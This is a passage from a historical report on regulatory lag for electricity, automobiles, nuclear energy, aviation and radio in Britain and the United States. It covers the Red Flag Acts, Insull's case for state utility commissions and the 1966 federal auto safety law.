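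Some companies found ways around the Act. A local authority's powers depended on its control of the streets, so the Liverpool Electric Supply Company strung its cables over roofs. Private companies also supplied Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton without authorization. Brighton's council had obtained an order in 1883, but neither used it nor passed it on to the company already lighting the town.

The buyouts also turned out better than investors had feared. Of the 17 private companies that local authorities bought before 1914, only one sold under compulsion, and the average return over the companies' lives was 11.1 percent a year. Liverpool paid £405,000 in 1896 for a company with a nominal capital of £250,000. But nearly all of these sales came after Parliament had improved the terms, and Liverpool's agreement valued the company as a going concern, so the sales are weak evidence of what investors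 would have received under the original clause.

The crash best explains why the boom ended in 1882, but the Act better explains why so little replaced it. Rayleigh argued that labor was cheap and capital was available from 1884 to 1886, when companies were asking Parliament for better terms. Even he did not altogether regret the "wet blanket" that the Act had thrown over the speculation of 1882. He thought the serious harm had come in the two years before he spoke.

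### New York's overhead wires

American lighting companies usually obtained a charter under state law and then a franchise from the city, which let them use its streets. New York's Common Council let several companies put up poles. By the mid-1880s their wires ran overhead alongside telegraph, telephone and fire-alarm lines, many of them poorly insulated or abandoned.

The state legislature passed its first law on the problem in 1884. Van Brunt recounts what followed in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, an 1889 court opinion. The law ordered all electric wires in large cities underground by November 1, 1885, but companies could not comply because nobody had built conduits to hold the wires. In 1885 the legislature created a commission to approve or design the conduits, which officials called subways. In 1887 it gave the job to a Board of Electrical Control that included the mayor.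 Once a subway was ready, the Board could give companies 90 days to move their wires, after which the city would take the old ones down.

The companies fought these laws in court. According to a city history from the City University of New York, businessmen such as Jay Gould of Western Union won injunctions whenever the city tried to bury the wires. In April 1889, the federal circuit court for the Southern District of New York ruled against Western Union and upheld the laws of 1884 and 1885. Most of the lighting wires were still overhead five years after the first law was passed.

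On October 9, 1889, after several accidents, the Board told companies to stop using overhead lighting wires until its expert certified them as safe. Two days later John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, touched a telegraph wire that had come into contact with a high-voltage lighting line some blocks away. The current killed him in front of a lunchtime crowd, and his body hung in the wires. On October 12 the mayor ordered the commissioner of public works to remove all badly insulated lighting wires.

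According to h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks*, the Evening World counted two deaths and 17 injuries from the wires in the previous two years. The toll was small compared with that of a steamboat explosion, but the victims included pedestrians and people in their own homes. Some residents became afraid to touch a doorbell. Like the disaster at Armagh, Feeks's death was a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that puts a known problem at the top of the political agenda. But the laws were already in place, and the Board had acted two days before he died.

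The companies obtained an injunction that stopped the removals until they had received notice and time for repairs. They blamed the Board for the state of the wires, saying it had refused them permits to repair the old lines and had not provided enough subways to replace them. Van Brunt's court rejected this excuse in December, holding that a company unfairly refused a permit could have gone to court, and that "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure".

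The court made little use of the new laws in its ruling on the most famous early enforcement of electrical safety. It relied mainly on public nuisance, a doctrine much older than electric light. Van Brunt held that neither the Board's resolution nor the mayor's order had given the commissioner any additional power, since the subways were not ready. The commissioner could remove a deadly wire because any citizen could remove a public nuisance that endangered life. A second judge, Barrett, did think that the 1887 law allowed the Board to withdraw permission for dangerous wires.

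City crews then cut down miles of wire. Within days, newspapers reported that the Brush company had dismissed its workers and that New York was preparing to return to gas lighting. The removals continued into 1890.

### Safety as a weapon against a rival

Edison's companies sold direct current at low voltage, which they could deliver economically only about a mile from the station. Their rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, using transformers to send it through thin wires at around 1,000 volts and lower the voltage near the customer. This made it cheaper to serve scattered buildings, but a bare high-voltage wire could easily kill.

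A few weeks after Feeks died, Edison, in *Dangers of Electric Lighting*, blamed New York's high number of accidents on the city having more wires per square mile than any other in America. He thought burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes and buildings. He wanted limits on voltage, and would have preferred to ban alternating current altogether. Edison had a genuine safety argument, but he also stood to gain from these restrictions.

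Harold Brown, an engineer who had publicly killed animals with alternating current to demonstrate its dangers, also supported a voltage limit. In the *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* of November 7, 1889, he reported that New York's Health Department had recommended a limit of 260 volts for alternating current, which he hoped the city would adopt. He claimed that the current had killed 40 people, 11 of them in the past three months. Edison's own system ran at 110 to 220 volts, so the limit would have removed Westinghouse's main commercial advantage without affecting Edison's business.

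The campaign for a voltage limit failed. Edison testified for one in person in Virginia in 1890, but the legislature did not pass it. High-voltage lines for arc lamps could kill whether they carried direct or alternating current, and good insulation reduced the danger from both. Rules against exposed wires applied equally to both systems, so they gave less help to either side.

### The National Electrical Code

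Bad wiring indoors could still start a fire after the wires outside were buried. Fire insurers dealt with this danger sooner than most legislatures. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued rules for electric lighting in 1881, and British electrical engineers published their own in 1882. Owners had good reason to comply because an insurer could charge more for a badly wired building or refuse to cover it. By the mid-1890s at least five sets of rules were in use in the United States, and an installation that satisfied one insurer might not satisfy another.

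Insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies met in New York in 1896 to agree on a single set of rules. The resulting National Electrical Code of 1897, which was not binding by itself, covered matters such as the size and insulation of wires, the placing of fuses and the fitting of switches.

Cities and later states gave the electrical code legal force by adopting it in their own ordinances and building laws, often with permits and inspectors. This meant they didn't each have to employ experts to write technical rules. Because they adopted the code separately, it has no single date of adoption in the United States, and a building in one city could be subject to it decades before an identical one elsewhere. Federal workplace safety rules incorporated the code only in the early 1970s.

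### Why Samuel Insull asked for regulation

Price regulation had a different history, and one of its early advocates ran a utility. Samuel Insull came from England to work as Edison's private secretary and took over the small Chicago Edison Company in 1892. On June 7, 1898, as president of the National Electric Light Association, he told its members that public authorities should control their prices. Bradley (2010) reprints much of the speech in *The Insull Speech of 1898*, a post on a free-market blog, and reports that most other executives opposed Insull at first.

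Insull worried about the alternatives. City councils could grant competing franchises, as Chicago's had done many times, or build municipal plants, an idea that was gaining support among reformers. He argued that a city would run its plant for political ends and could not effectively supervise an industry it also operated.

He argued that competition raised prices in the long run. Rival companies built two sets of wires where one would have been enough, and lenders charged more because either company might fail. The companies eventually merged, but customers still had to pay for the duplicate plant and expensive loans. Interest was by far the largest part of the cost of electricity. If a company had invested five dollars for every dollar of annual sales, each additional percentage point of interest would use up five cents of every dollar it took in.

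He therefore proposed that one company have the exclusive right to serve a territory and, in exchange, that a public body set its prices at cost "plus a reasonable profit". The safer the company's position, the less it would pay for capital. Customers could benefit from lower prices, and investors would gain protection from competitors and some assurance of a return.

In the passages of the speech that Bradley reprints, Insull left open who should exercise control, though the speech is often remembered as a call for state commissions. He mentioned commissions favorably but also spoke of franchises that would preserve municipal control. He later became a clearer advocate of state regulation. *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (McDonald, 1958), a sympathetic account, credits him with fighting hard and effectively for it. Another attraction of a state commission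 for a company like his was that it moved decisions away from aldermen who could threaten a franchise or demand favors at each renewal.

### The state commissions

Massachusetts had started earlier, creating a board to supervise gas companies in 1885 under a law that Bradley says the Boston Gas Company largely drafted. The state extended the board's authority to electric lighting in 1887. Wisconsin and New York passed much broader laws in 1907, which became models for other states. By the early 1920s, more than 30 states had commissions with power over electric utilities. Insull's state, Illinois, did not pass its law until 1913, 15 years after his speech.

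The Wisconsin law let its commission set rates, require uniform accounts and determine the value of a utility's property. In return, a company could exchange its fixed-term franchise for a permit with no end date, and a competitor could enter only if the commission found that the public needed a second company. A city could still buy the utility, but the commission set the price. A company with the new permit no longer had to recover its investment before a fixed date, a problem that had troubled British investors under the Act of 1882.

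Reformers, as well as Insull and his allies, brought this about. Governors Robert La Follette of Wisconsin and Charles Evans Hughes of New York had built their careers on opposing the power of large companies. Many reformers also thought that city councils had been too weak or corrupt to control utilities. *Regulations of Urban Utilities in Iowa* (Downey, 1912) devotes a chapter to the failure of local regulation and lists excessive charges, inadequate service and inflated capital among the reasons for a state commission. The industry's trade association did not endorse commissions until 1907, when several states were already considering them. The laws passed because reformers who wanted lower prices and companies that wanted security could both support state commissions, though they hoped for different decisions from them.

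### Holding companies and the Acts of 1935

State commissions regulated the local companies that sold electricity, but during the 1920s control of those companies passed to holding companies, which owned shares in utilities across many states. A commission could examine a local company's rates but had little authority over a parent in another state, even when the parent charged its subsidiary high fees for engineering or management. By 1932 the eight largest holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity industry.

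They often stacked one company on top of another. Suppose an operating company had assets of $100 million, half financed by bonds and half by voting shares. A holding company could control it by buying half of the shares, for $25 million. If each holding company also raised half its money through bonds, a second one could control the first with $6.25 million, and a third could control the second with less than $1.6 million. Profits multiplied at each level in good years, but a modest fall in the operating company's earnings could leave the companies at the top unable to pay their debts.

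Insull built one of the largest of these structures. It collapsed after the crash of 1929, and Middle West Utilities, his main holding company, went into receivership in April 1932. Thousands of small investors lost their savings. Insull fled to Europe, returned under arrest in 1934, and was acquitted in three trials.

States had also lost power over sales across their borders. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Attleboro* case that Rhode Island could not set the price of electricity that one of its companies sold to a utility in Massachusetts. *Wabash* had created a similar gap in railroad regulation in 1886, which Congress filled within months, but it took eight years to fill this one. Sales between states were still a small part of the electricity business in 1927, so fewer customers had reason to complain.

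In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the holding companies, and the inquiry lasted until 1935. By the time President Franklin Roosevelt asked for legislation, Congress had years of testimony on inflated assets and hidden fees. The companies campaigned heavily against the bill. A Senate committee under Hugo Black found that they had sent members of Congress telegrams signed with the names of people who had never agreed to them.

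Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Act on August 26, 1935. Its first part, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also required the Commission to break up scattered systems and remove unnecessary layers, although the House had forced Roosevelt to accept a weaker version than he wanted. The second part, the Federal Power Act, gave the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale prices. The agency had licensed hydroelectric dams since 1920 but had never had general control of the industry. States continued to regulate household prices.

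Several of the largest holding companies refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in March 1938. Most of the breakups took place in the 1940s. The lag is therefore at least three years longer if measured to effective enforcement rather than to the date of the Act.

### Safety rules and price rules compared

In the table, the count starts with Godalming in 1881 for Britain and with Edison's Pearl Street station, which opened in New York in September 1882, for the United States. Starting instead with the arc-lighting station that opened in San Francisco in 1879 would add three years to the American figures.

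| Jurisdiction | Safety rules | Years | Price and ownership rules | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1882, conditions in licences and orders | 1 | 1882, purchase clause and price limits | 1 |
| Britain, after amendment | No separate reform | – | 1888, longer term and better purchase price | 7 |
| New York | 1884, law on burying wires | 2 | 1907, state commissions | 25 |
| New York, first large-scale enforcement | 1889, removal of dangerous wires | 7 | – | – |
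| United States, federal | Early 1970s, electrical code in workplaces | About 90 | 1935, holding companies and interstate wholesale prices | 53 |

The 25-year figure for New York's price rules leaves out any conditions the city attached to its franchises, and Massachusetts had a board 20 years before New York had its commissions. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of rule was large. In Britain, one permission covered both safety and prices, while American cities controlled the streets and left most pricing to competition until the companies began to merge.

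Price regulation also required much more information than safety inspection. An inspector could see that a wire had lost its insulation, but a commission setting a reasonable price first had to decide what the company's property was worth, which of its expenses were necessary and how much profit investors needed.

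## When did automobiles come under binding rules, and what made it possible?

Parliament set speed limits for self-propelled road vehicles in 1861, 25 years before Karl Benz patented his petrol car, so Britain's regulatory lag for automobiles is negative if measured from their invention. In the United States, New York began registering cars in 1901, five years after the Duryea brothers built the first batch of American cars for sale. But Congress did not order general safety standards for car design until 1966, when road accidents were killing about 50,000 Americans a year.

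### The Locomotive Acts

Steam carriages carried paying passengers on British roads in the 1830s. John Agnew, who has written several studies of early road steam, notes that one of Walter Hancock's carriages took 2,980 people around London in about a month in 1836. These services had disappeared long before Parliament passed any law on road locomotives. By 1860 most steam vehicles on the roads were traction engines, slow machines weighing many tons that hauled heavy loads or worked on farms.

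Parliament said it passed the *Locomotive Act 1861* because road engines were "likely to become common". The Act was partly meant to help them. Some local turnpike tolls were high enough to keep engines off the road, so Parliament replaced them with uniform tolls. The Act also set speed limits of 10 miles per hour in the country and 5 in towns, required a crew of at least two, and let the Home Secretary restrict the hours of travel in districts where engines were a danger or a nuisance.

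This last power caused the most trouble. The Home Secretary told the Commons in 1865 that he had never banned engines from a district outright, but had often restricted them to night hours, usually from 10 or 11 p.m. to 6 or 7 a.m. (Hansard). Agnew points out that under such an order a ploughing engine could not travel by road between fields during the day.

Engine owners and farmers campaigned against the orders, which led to the Locomotives Act of 1865, later notorious as the Red Flag Act. It cut the speed limits to 4 miles per hour and 2 in towns, with a fine of up to £10. It also required three attendants, one of them to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help them with frightened horses. In exchange, Parliament allowed larger engines and let farmers use steam ploughs close to a road. Local authorities could still restrict hours, and towns such as Cambridge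 and Dover soon did.

Members of Parliament had little evidence for the Red Flag Act's figure of 60 yards, the distance a man had to keep ahead of an engine. Some wanted 100, while others thought that a man that far ahead would be out of the driver's sight. In committee they voted 90 to 32 to make 60 yards the maximum, but the final Act made it the minimum. At the third reading, a Mr. Greenwood opposed the bill as too permissive because he thought it would let engines onto narrow roads that could not bear them (Hansard).

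Steam coaches had already gone when Parliament passed the Acts, and the engines' owners were among those pressing for a new law in 1865. Both facts count against the claim in *The growth of motor traffic*, part of the 1963 report *Traffic in Towns* for the British government, that the Acts were meant to protect railways from steam coaches. Railway companies may well have welcomed the restrictions, however.

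In 1877 one member of Parliament called the flag a useless precaution (Hansard), and the next year Parliament dropped the requirement for England. The 1878 Act kept the speed limits and still required someone to walk at least 20 yards ahead. It also let counties charge for licences and make bylaws, and some counties used these powers to keep requiring a flag. Montgomery, in *PastImperfect*, calls the belief that every car needed a flag until 1896 one of the most enduring myths of early motoring. Members of Parliament shared this belief at the time. In 1896 one told the Commons that the walker had to wave a red flag 20 yards ahead (Hansard), and the government's spokesman in the Lords said the walker had to be 40 yards ahead, a distance found in neither Act.

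### British motor law from 1896 to 1930

That spokesman, Lord Harris, introduced a bill to free light vehicles from the old rules. The existing law defined "locomotive" so broadly that the courts had applied it to a motor tricycle, which therefore needed three attendants. Harris admitted that officials had drafted the bill "in the dark", because Britain had no experience of light motor vehicles (Hansard). Their draft set no numerical speed limit and covered only vehicles up to two tons, which would have excluded the electric omnibuses that promoters wanted to run in London.

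Parliament corrected both points in the Locomotives on Highways Act 1896. The text on vLex (*Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*) exempts vehicles under three tons from the old rules. The Act capped their speed at 14 miles per hour, which the Local Government Board reduced to 12. Motorists drove from London to Brighton on November 14, the day the law took effect. According to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014), the run marked the start of the new Act, not the repeal of the Red Flag Act. The old limits of 4 and 2 miles per hour survived for heavy engines, and in 1916 *The Law of Locomotives*, in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, still advised employers to give drivers a list of rules that included them.

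Cars soon went faster than 12 miles per hour, and the police had no reliable way to trace a driver who failed to stop. The government proposed to abolish the speed limit if motorists accepted number plates. The Commons insisted on keeping a limit but raised it to 20 miles per hour. The Motor Car Act of 1903 also made reckless driving an offence and required every driver to hold a licence. A licence cost five shillings and involved no test, so its main use was to identify drivers.

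Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles by 1914 and more than two million by 1930, when road accidents killed over 7,000 people. Most drivers ignored the speed limit of 20 miles per hour, and the Road Traffic Act of 1930 abolished it for ordinary cars. The Act also required drivers to insure against injuring other people, strengthened the law on dangerous driving, and required bus operators to obtain a licence for each service. In 1934 Parliament restored a speed limit in built-up areas, now 30 miles per hour, and introduced a compulsory test for new drivers.

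### Did the red flag cripple the British car industry?

The Act of 1865 is now a standard example of regulating too early. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, uses it to warn against hasty rules for AI. The article argues that the law denied the public the benefit of faster travel by keeping cars to walking pace. It also claims, without citing casualty figures, that many more people were harmed after the repeal because they had never learned to expect fast vehicles.

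Nobody had a petrol car to sell during the law's first two decades, so it cannot have set back British car manufacturing by three decades, as has been claimed. *The growth of motor traffic* dates the first motor vehicle on British roads, a Benz three-wheeler, to 1888. The law could therefore have delayed the petrol car in Britain by 8 to 10 years, and according to the same report it held the invention back for only "a few years".

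Those years mattered because French firms began selling cars in the early 1890s, while Harris told the Lords that people who wanted to make them in Britain faced impediments "which did not exist elsewhere". Few customers would have bought a car that had to follow a man on foot. The law may also have discouraged British engineers from developing light steam carriages like those Amédée Bollée developed in France from 1873. This is the strongest argument that the damage began early, but it is hard to test because Britain's earlier steam carriages had failed before any Locomotive Act existed.

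The industry also had problems that the law did not cause. The Spectator attributes its slow start to restrictive legislation, patent problems, social and financial structures, and an excellent rail network. John Scott Montagu, an early motorist and member of Parliament, told fellow motorists in 1900 that the industry suffered from unsound finance and boards that lacked practical motorists. According to Veteran Car Run, he was especially scathing about Harry Lawson, a promoter who had bought up patents that turned out to have little or no value. Lawson had set up his patent syndicate in 1895, before the law changed. As with electric lighting in 1882, restrictive law and unsound finance came so close together that historians cannot easily separate their effects.

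Any damage the red flag law did to the British car industry seems to have been temporary. In 1913 Britain made about 34,000 motor vehicles, fewer than France, which made about 45,000, but more than Germany, where Benz and Daimler had invented the petrol car and there was no red flag law. The United States made nearly half a million. The law probably delayed the start of the British industry by several years, but it explains little about the industry's position by 1913.

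### Cars, drivers and streets in the United States

A few American states copied the red flag rule. AEI mentions an 1894 Vermont law, which the state repealed two years later. The more lasting rules began with identifying cars. A 1901 New York law required owners to register with the state for a dollar and display their initials on the vehicle. Most states had a similar system by the mid-1910s, and the fees helped pay for roads.

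Driver licensing came next but spread much more slowly. Massachusetts and Missouri introduced licences in 1903, and Rhode Island added a driving test in 1908. South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954. As with the National Electrical Code, there is no single date for when America began to license drivers.

Cities wrote their own traffic rules, so driving that was legal in one city could be illegal in the next. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a national conference on street safety. It led to a model vehicle code for states in 1926 and a model traffic ordinance for cities in 1928. Neither was binding until a legislature or council enacted it, but many did. The codes also set rules for where pedestrians could cross, which gave drivers a stronger claim to streets where people had walked freely.

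In 1935 Congress put interstate trucks and buses under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated the railroads. The Commission controlled market entry and rates, and it could set safety rules for these vehicles. For private cars, state laws commonly required working brakes, lamps and a horn. These laws helped drivers avoid collisions, but manufacturers had almost no legal duty to protect the people inside a car if one happened.

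### Why the design of the car came last

The Federal Highway Administration explains that, until the 1960s, safety policy focused on the road and the driver and neglected the vehicle. Carmakers had supported better roads and driver training for decades, while making their cars bigger, more powerful and faster. They believed safety did not sell. Many in the industry cited 1956, when Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts and Chevrolet outsold it.

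The industry also had evidence for blaming drivers. Police investigated crashes to see who had broken the law, and they could usually find someone who had been speeding, drinking or not paying attention. But the cause of a crash may not be the cause of the injury. If a careless driver hits a tree, a rigid steering column may kill him, when he might have survived with one that collapsed on impact.

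Hugh De Haven, who had survived an aircraft collision while training as a pilot in the First World War, did much to establish this distinction. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body could withstand very large forces if they were spread over enough distance and area.

A person who slows steadily from speed *v* to a stop over distance *d* decelerates at *v*²/2*d*. From 30 miles per hour, that is about 15 times the acceleration of gravity for someone who stops over two feet, and about 180 times for a head that stops in two inches against a hard dashboard. Padding, seat belts and crumpling metal all reduce the deceleration by lengthening the stopping distance.

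De Haven's group at Cornell collected reports of car crashes in the 1950s and found that doors often burst open and that people who were thrown out were much more likely to die. John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to test how much deceleration the body could withstand. In 1954 he survived a stop from more than 600 miles per hour, with a peak deceleration of over 40 times gravity. The epidemiologist William Haddon argued that public health officials should study crash injuries as they would a disease, by finding out what caused them and where officials could most easily intervene. This research gave legislators a target that did not depend on drivers becoming more careful.

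### Nader, General Motors and the Act of 1966

Congress had already acted in small ways, authorizing standards for brake fluid and seat belts in the early 1960s and requiring safety features in cars bought by the federal government in 1964. On March 22, 1965, a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. That July, General Motors executives admitted to the subcommittee that GM had spent a little over $1 million on safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit.

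Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had been advising the subcommittee, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He began with the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for sudden loss of control, but much of the book applied the injury research to ordinary cars. He also accused the established safety organizations of focusing on drivers to suit the manufacturers. The hearings had begun eight months before the book appeared, although *This Day In History* traces the Act of 1966 directly to Nader's efforts.

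General Motors made the issue much harder to ignore by hiring private detectives early in 1966 to look into Nader's personal life. They questioned his acquaintances about his politics and relationships with women. In March, the company's president, James Roche, admitted this to the subcommittee and apologized. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), there had been 11 hearings by then, with 46 witnesses and 1,600 pages of testimony, and this work led directly to the safety bill. The Senate Commerce Committee then heard from another 40 witnesses. Robert Lutz, a General Motors executive in the 1960s, conceded half a century later that "there was definitely a role for government in auto safety".

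The carmakers resisted at first, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. After the scandal they could no longer expect to stop the bill, so they tried to limit it. A federal law could also help them, because states had begun to consider their own design standards, and building different cars for different states would be expensive. The Act preempted, or overrode, state law wherever a federal standard covered the same aspect of a car's performance.

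In *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, Nader recalls months of battles in both houses with the car companies' lawyer, Lloyd Cutler. The companies won some concessions. Congress rejected criminal penalties and capped civil ones at $1,000 per violation and $400,000 for a related series, a small sum for General Motors. But the Senate passed the bill 76–0 on June 24.

President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9, less than six months after Roche's apology. The scandal hastened the law much as the Armagh collision had hastened the British brake law, although no single crash prompted it. In the LBJ Library's *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966), Johnson compared the 614 Americans killed on the roads over Labor Day weekend with the 29 servicemen killed in Vietnam.

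The Act required the government to issue safety standards for all new cars. Manufacturers had to certify that their cars met the standards and notify owners of safety defects. The first standards applied mainly to cars built from January 1968 and covered seat belts, steering columns that gave way on impact, windshields, door latches and brakes. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, pushed states to improve their programs for drivers and roads. The standards took effect 74 years after Vermont's red flag law, when the car was a mature product. The economist Carlota Perez places the 1960s late in the car's spread through the economy.

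### Were the roads becoming more dangerous?

Road deaths rose by nearly 30 percent from 1960 to 1965, and the encyclopedia entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* reports that experts expected 100,000 deaths a year by 1975. The National Safety Council put the 1965 toll at 49,000. An advocate's anniversary article in Common Dreams (2016) gives 50,894 deaths for 1966, or 5.50 per 100 million vehicle miles. The table lists this alongside federal figures for other years.

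| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.09 |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 5.06 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 54,589 | 4.33 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |

The risk per mile had already fallen by more than three-quarters before the Act, as it had for steamboats before Congress regulated them. It rose only slightly in the early 1960s, so most of the increase in deaths came from more driving. After 1966 the risk per mile fell again, while total deaths stayed above 50,000 for several years. Neither column can show what the standards achieved, because the risk might have fallen without them.

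### What did the federal standards achieve?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether safety regulation had reduced highway deaths. Engineering studies at the time implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the equipment the law required. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how deaths varied with factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then projected what the death rate would have been through 1972 without the law, and found that the actual rate was no lower.

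Peltzman's explanation was that people drive less carefully in safer cars. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less to lose by going faster. His figures over time suggested that the standards had saved some occupants, but that extra pedestrian deaths had cancelled out the gain.

Critics objected more to Peltzman's method than to his idea. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, argued in 1977 that Peltzman had counted deaths among motorcyclists and truck occupants, whose vehicles did not have to meet the car standards. Motorcycling was growing quickly, so rider deaths could have hidden an improvement in car safety. Old cars also stayed in use for years, so not every car on the road in 1972 had been built to the standards. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that Peltzman's result depended on the form of his equation, and that reasonable alternatives suggested the standards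 had saved lives.

In 1981, Robertson compared death rates for cars of different model years and concluded that federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. His comparison had a weakness too, because people who drive old cars differ from people who drive new ones, and old cars wear out. In 1984, Robert Crandall and Graham found some evidence that drivers did take more risks, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

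Seat belt laws later provided another test of Peltzman's explanation. If belts make drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise when a state requires people to wear them. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states over time and found no significant increase, although the laws saved fewer lives than the government had claimed. The standards therefore very probably reduced deaths overall, but estimates of the lives saved are likely too high if they assume no change in driving.

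The largest estimate of lives saved comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which now runs the federal program. In 2015 it calculated that vehicle safety technology had saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it, so not all of it can be attributed to the Act of 1966. Seat belts saved more than half of those lives, and most Americans did not wear them until states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984.

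## Which technologies were regulated quickly, and why?

Congress took control of nuclear energy within a year of the first atomic bombs, and Connecticut began licensing pilots eleven months after the first reliably documented airplane flight in the state. A survey limited to railways, electricity and cars leaves out such cases and makes long delay look universal. Congress also regulated medicines early, but weakly, and tightened the law after disasters.

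### Nuclear energy

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and President Harry Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* 360 days later, on August 1, 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members. The Commission became the owner of all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone else needed a licence to trade in mined uranium or to build equipment that used atomic energy. The Act also restricted information, and a person who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

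Congress wrote these rules before a civilian industry existed. It stated in the Act that the effects of civilian use "cannot now be determined" and that any law would need revision. Before licensing a commercial use, the Commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. Congress then had 90 days in session to respond.

The United States could regulate atomic energy quickly largely because the government already owned the technology. The Army had developed the bomb in secret, and companies such as DuPont had built and run plants for it under contract. No shareholders had put money into a private reactor, so nobody could object that the government was changing the terms of their investment, as British railway investors had when Parliament regulated railways. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 promised compensation to the few people who owned fissionable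 material.

The main dispute was over who in the government should be in charge. The War Department supported the May-Johnson bill, which gave military officers a large role. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists who had built the bomb became political activists to oppose the bill because they thought it would endanger research. They preferred Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which put civilians in control and became the basis of the Act. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, last-minute changes, including the heavy penalties for spreading secrets, defeated some of the scientists' aims.

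The one-year lag runs from 1945 to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a state monopoly on nuclear energy. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress replaced the Act in 1954 (a nine-year lag). The Atomic Energy Commission then both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress created a separate safety regulator in 1974 (a 29-year lag).

### Aircraft

Parliament passed its first law on flying in 1911, three years after Britain's first airplane flight. On May 21, 1911, an airplane hit spectators at the start of a race in Paris and killed the French war minister. Large crowds were about to gather in London for the coronation of George V, and Winston Churchill, then Home Secretary, asked for power to keep aircraft away from them.

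Churchill told the Commons that the bill could pass only if members generally agreed to it (Hansard (1911)). He therefore dropped one clause and cut the maximum penalty from two years in prison and a £500 fine to six months and £200. Arthur Lee, who spoke for members interested in aviation, doubted that any pilot had planned to fly over the coronation. He thought a law to keep "eminent persons" off the course would have been more useful in Paris. Hansard records that the bill received royal assent on June 2, four days after this debate and 12 days after the accident. The act only let the Home Secretary ban flying over particular areas. Churchill promised a fuller law within two sessions, but Parliament did not pass one until after the First World War.

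Connecticut's governor signed a broader law on June 8, 1911. It required owners to register and number their aircraft, and pilots to hold licences. The British Act was six days older, although DeLuca's *Airborne Pioneers* calls Connecticut's the world's first aviation law. Connecticut assigned enforcement to its Secretary of State and later to its Commissioner of Motor Vehicles, so the state did not need a new agency.

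Federal aviation law took much longer. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes several bills that failed in the early 1920s. Manufacturers distrusted one another, and defenders of states' rights feared federal control. The young airlines had no liability insurance and almost no airports, and much of the public doubted that flying was safe. Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it, though Downs considers this not quite accurate.

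In 1925 Congress let private companies carry air mail under contract, which gave investors a reason to want reliable routes and competent pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration's history *William P. MacCracken, Jr* says that commercial interests pushed the government to set safety standards. Downs gives more credit to President Calvin Coolidge. After a naval airship crashed in September 1925, General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the administration of neglecting aviation. Some of Mitchell's allies in Congress wanted a single department for military and civil flying. Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which recommended keeping the two separate and putting civil aviation under the Commerce Department. Downs's emphasis on Coolidge is plausible, because the industry had wanted a law for years without getting one. His account still needs some care as a source, because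 it has Wilbur Wright testifying to the board 13 years after Wright died.

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. Congress had dropped the criminal penalties in the House bill and strengthened the civil ones. It limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying, but made everyone using the airways obey federal traffic rules. The first regulations, issued on December 31, required aircraft to carry identification numbers and mechanics to hold licences. According to the FAA, owners, pilots and mechanics who failed to apply as required faced a $500 fine.

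The Act also committed the government to building lighted airways, which private companies could hardly have afforded. The airlines therefore gained navigation aids as well as rules that might reassure passengers and insurers. One weakness was that the officials who ran the beacons also investigated accidents that a faulty beacon might have helped cause.

### Radio

American radio law began with a ship collision in which radio saved almost everyone aboard. On January 23, 1909, the liner *Republic* collided with an Italian ship in fog off Nantucket. The *Republic*'s radio operator called for help on battery power, and rescuers took off about 1,650 people from the two ships. Six were reported lost. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reports that 26 days after the collision, a House committee approved a bill requiring radio on passenger ships, but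 the session ended before Congress could pass it.

A similar bill became law in June 1910. It required ocean-going ships with at least 50 passengers to carry a skilled operator and a radio with a range of 100 miles. Radio companies had supported the earlier bill because it would bring them customers without restricting what they did.

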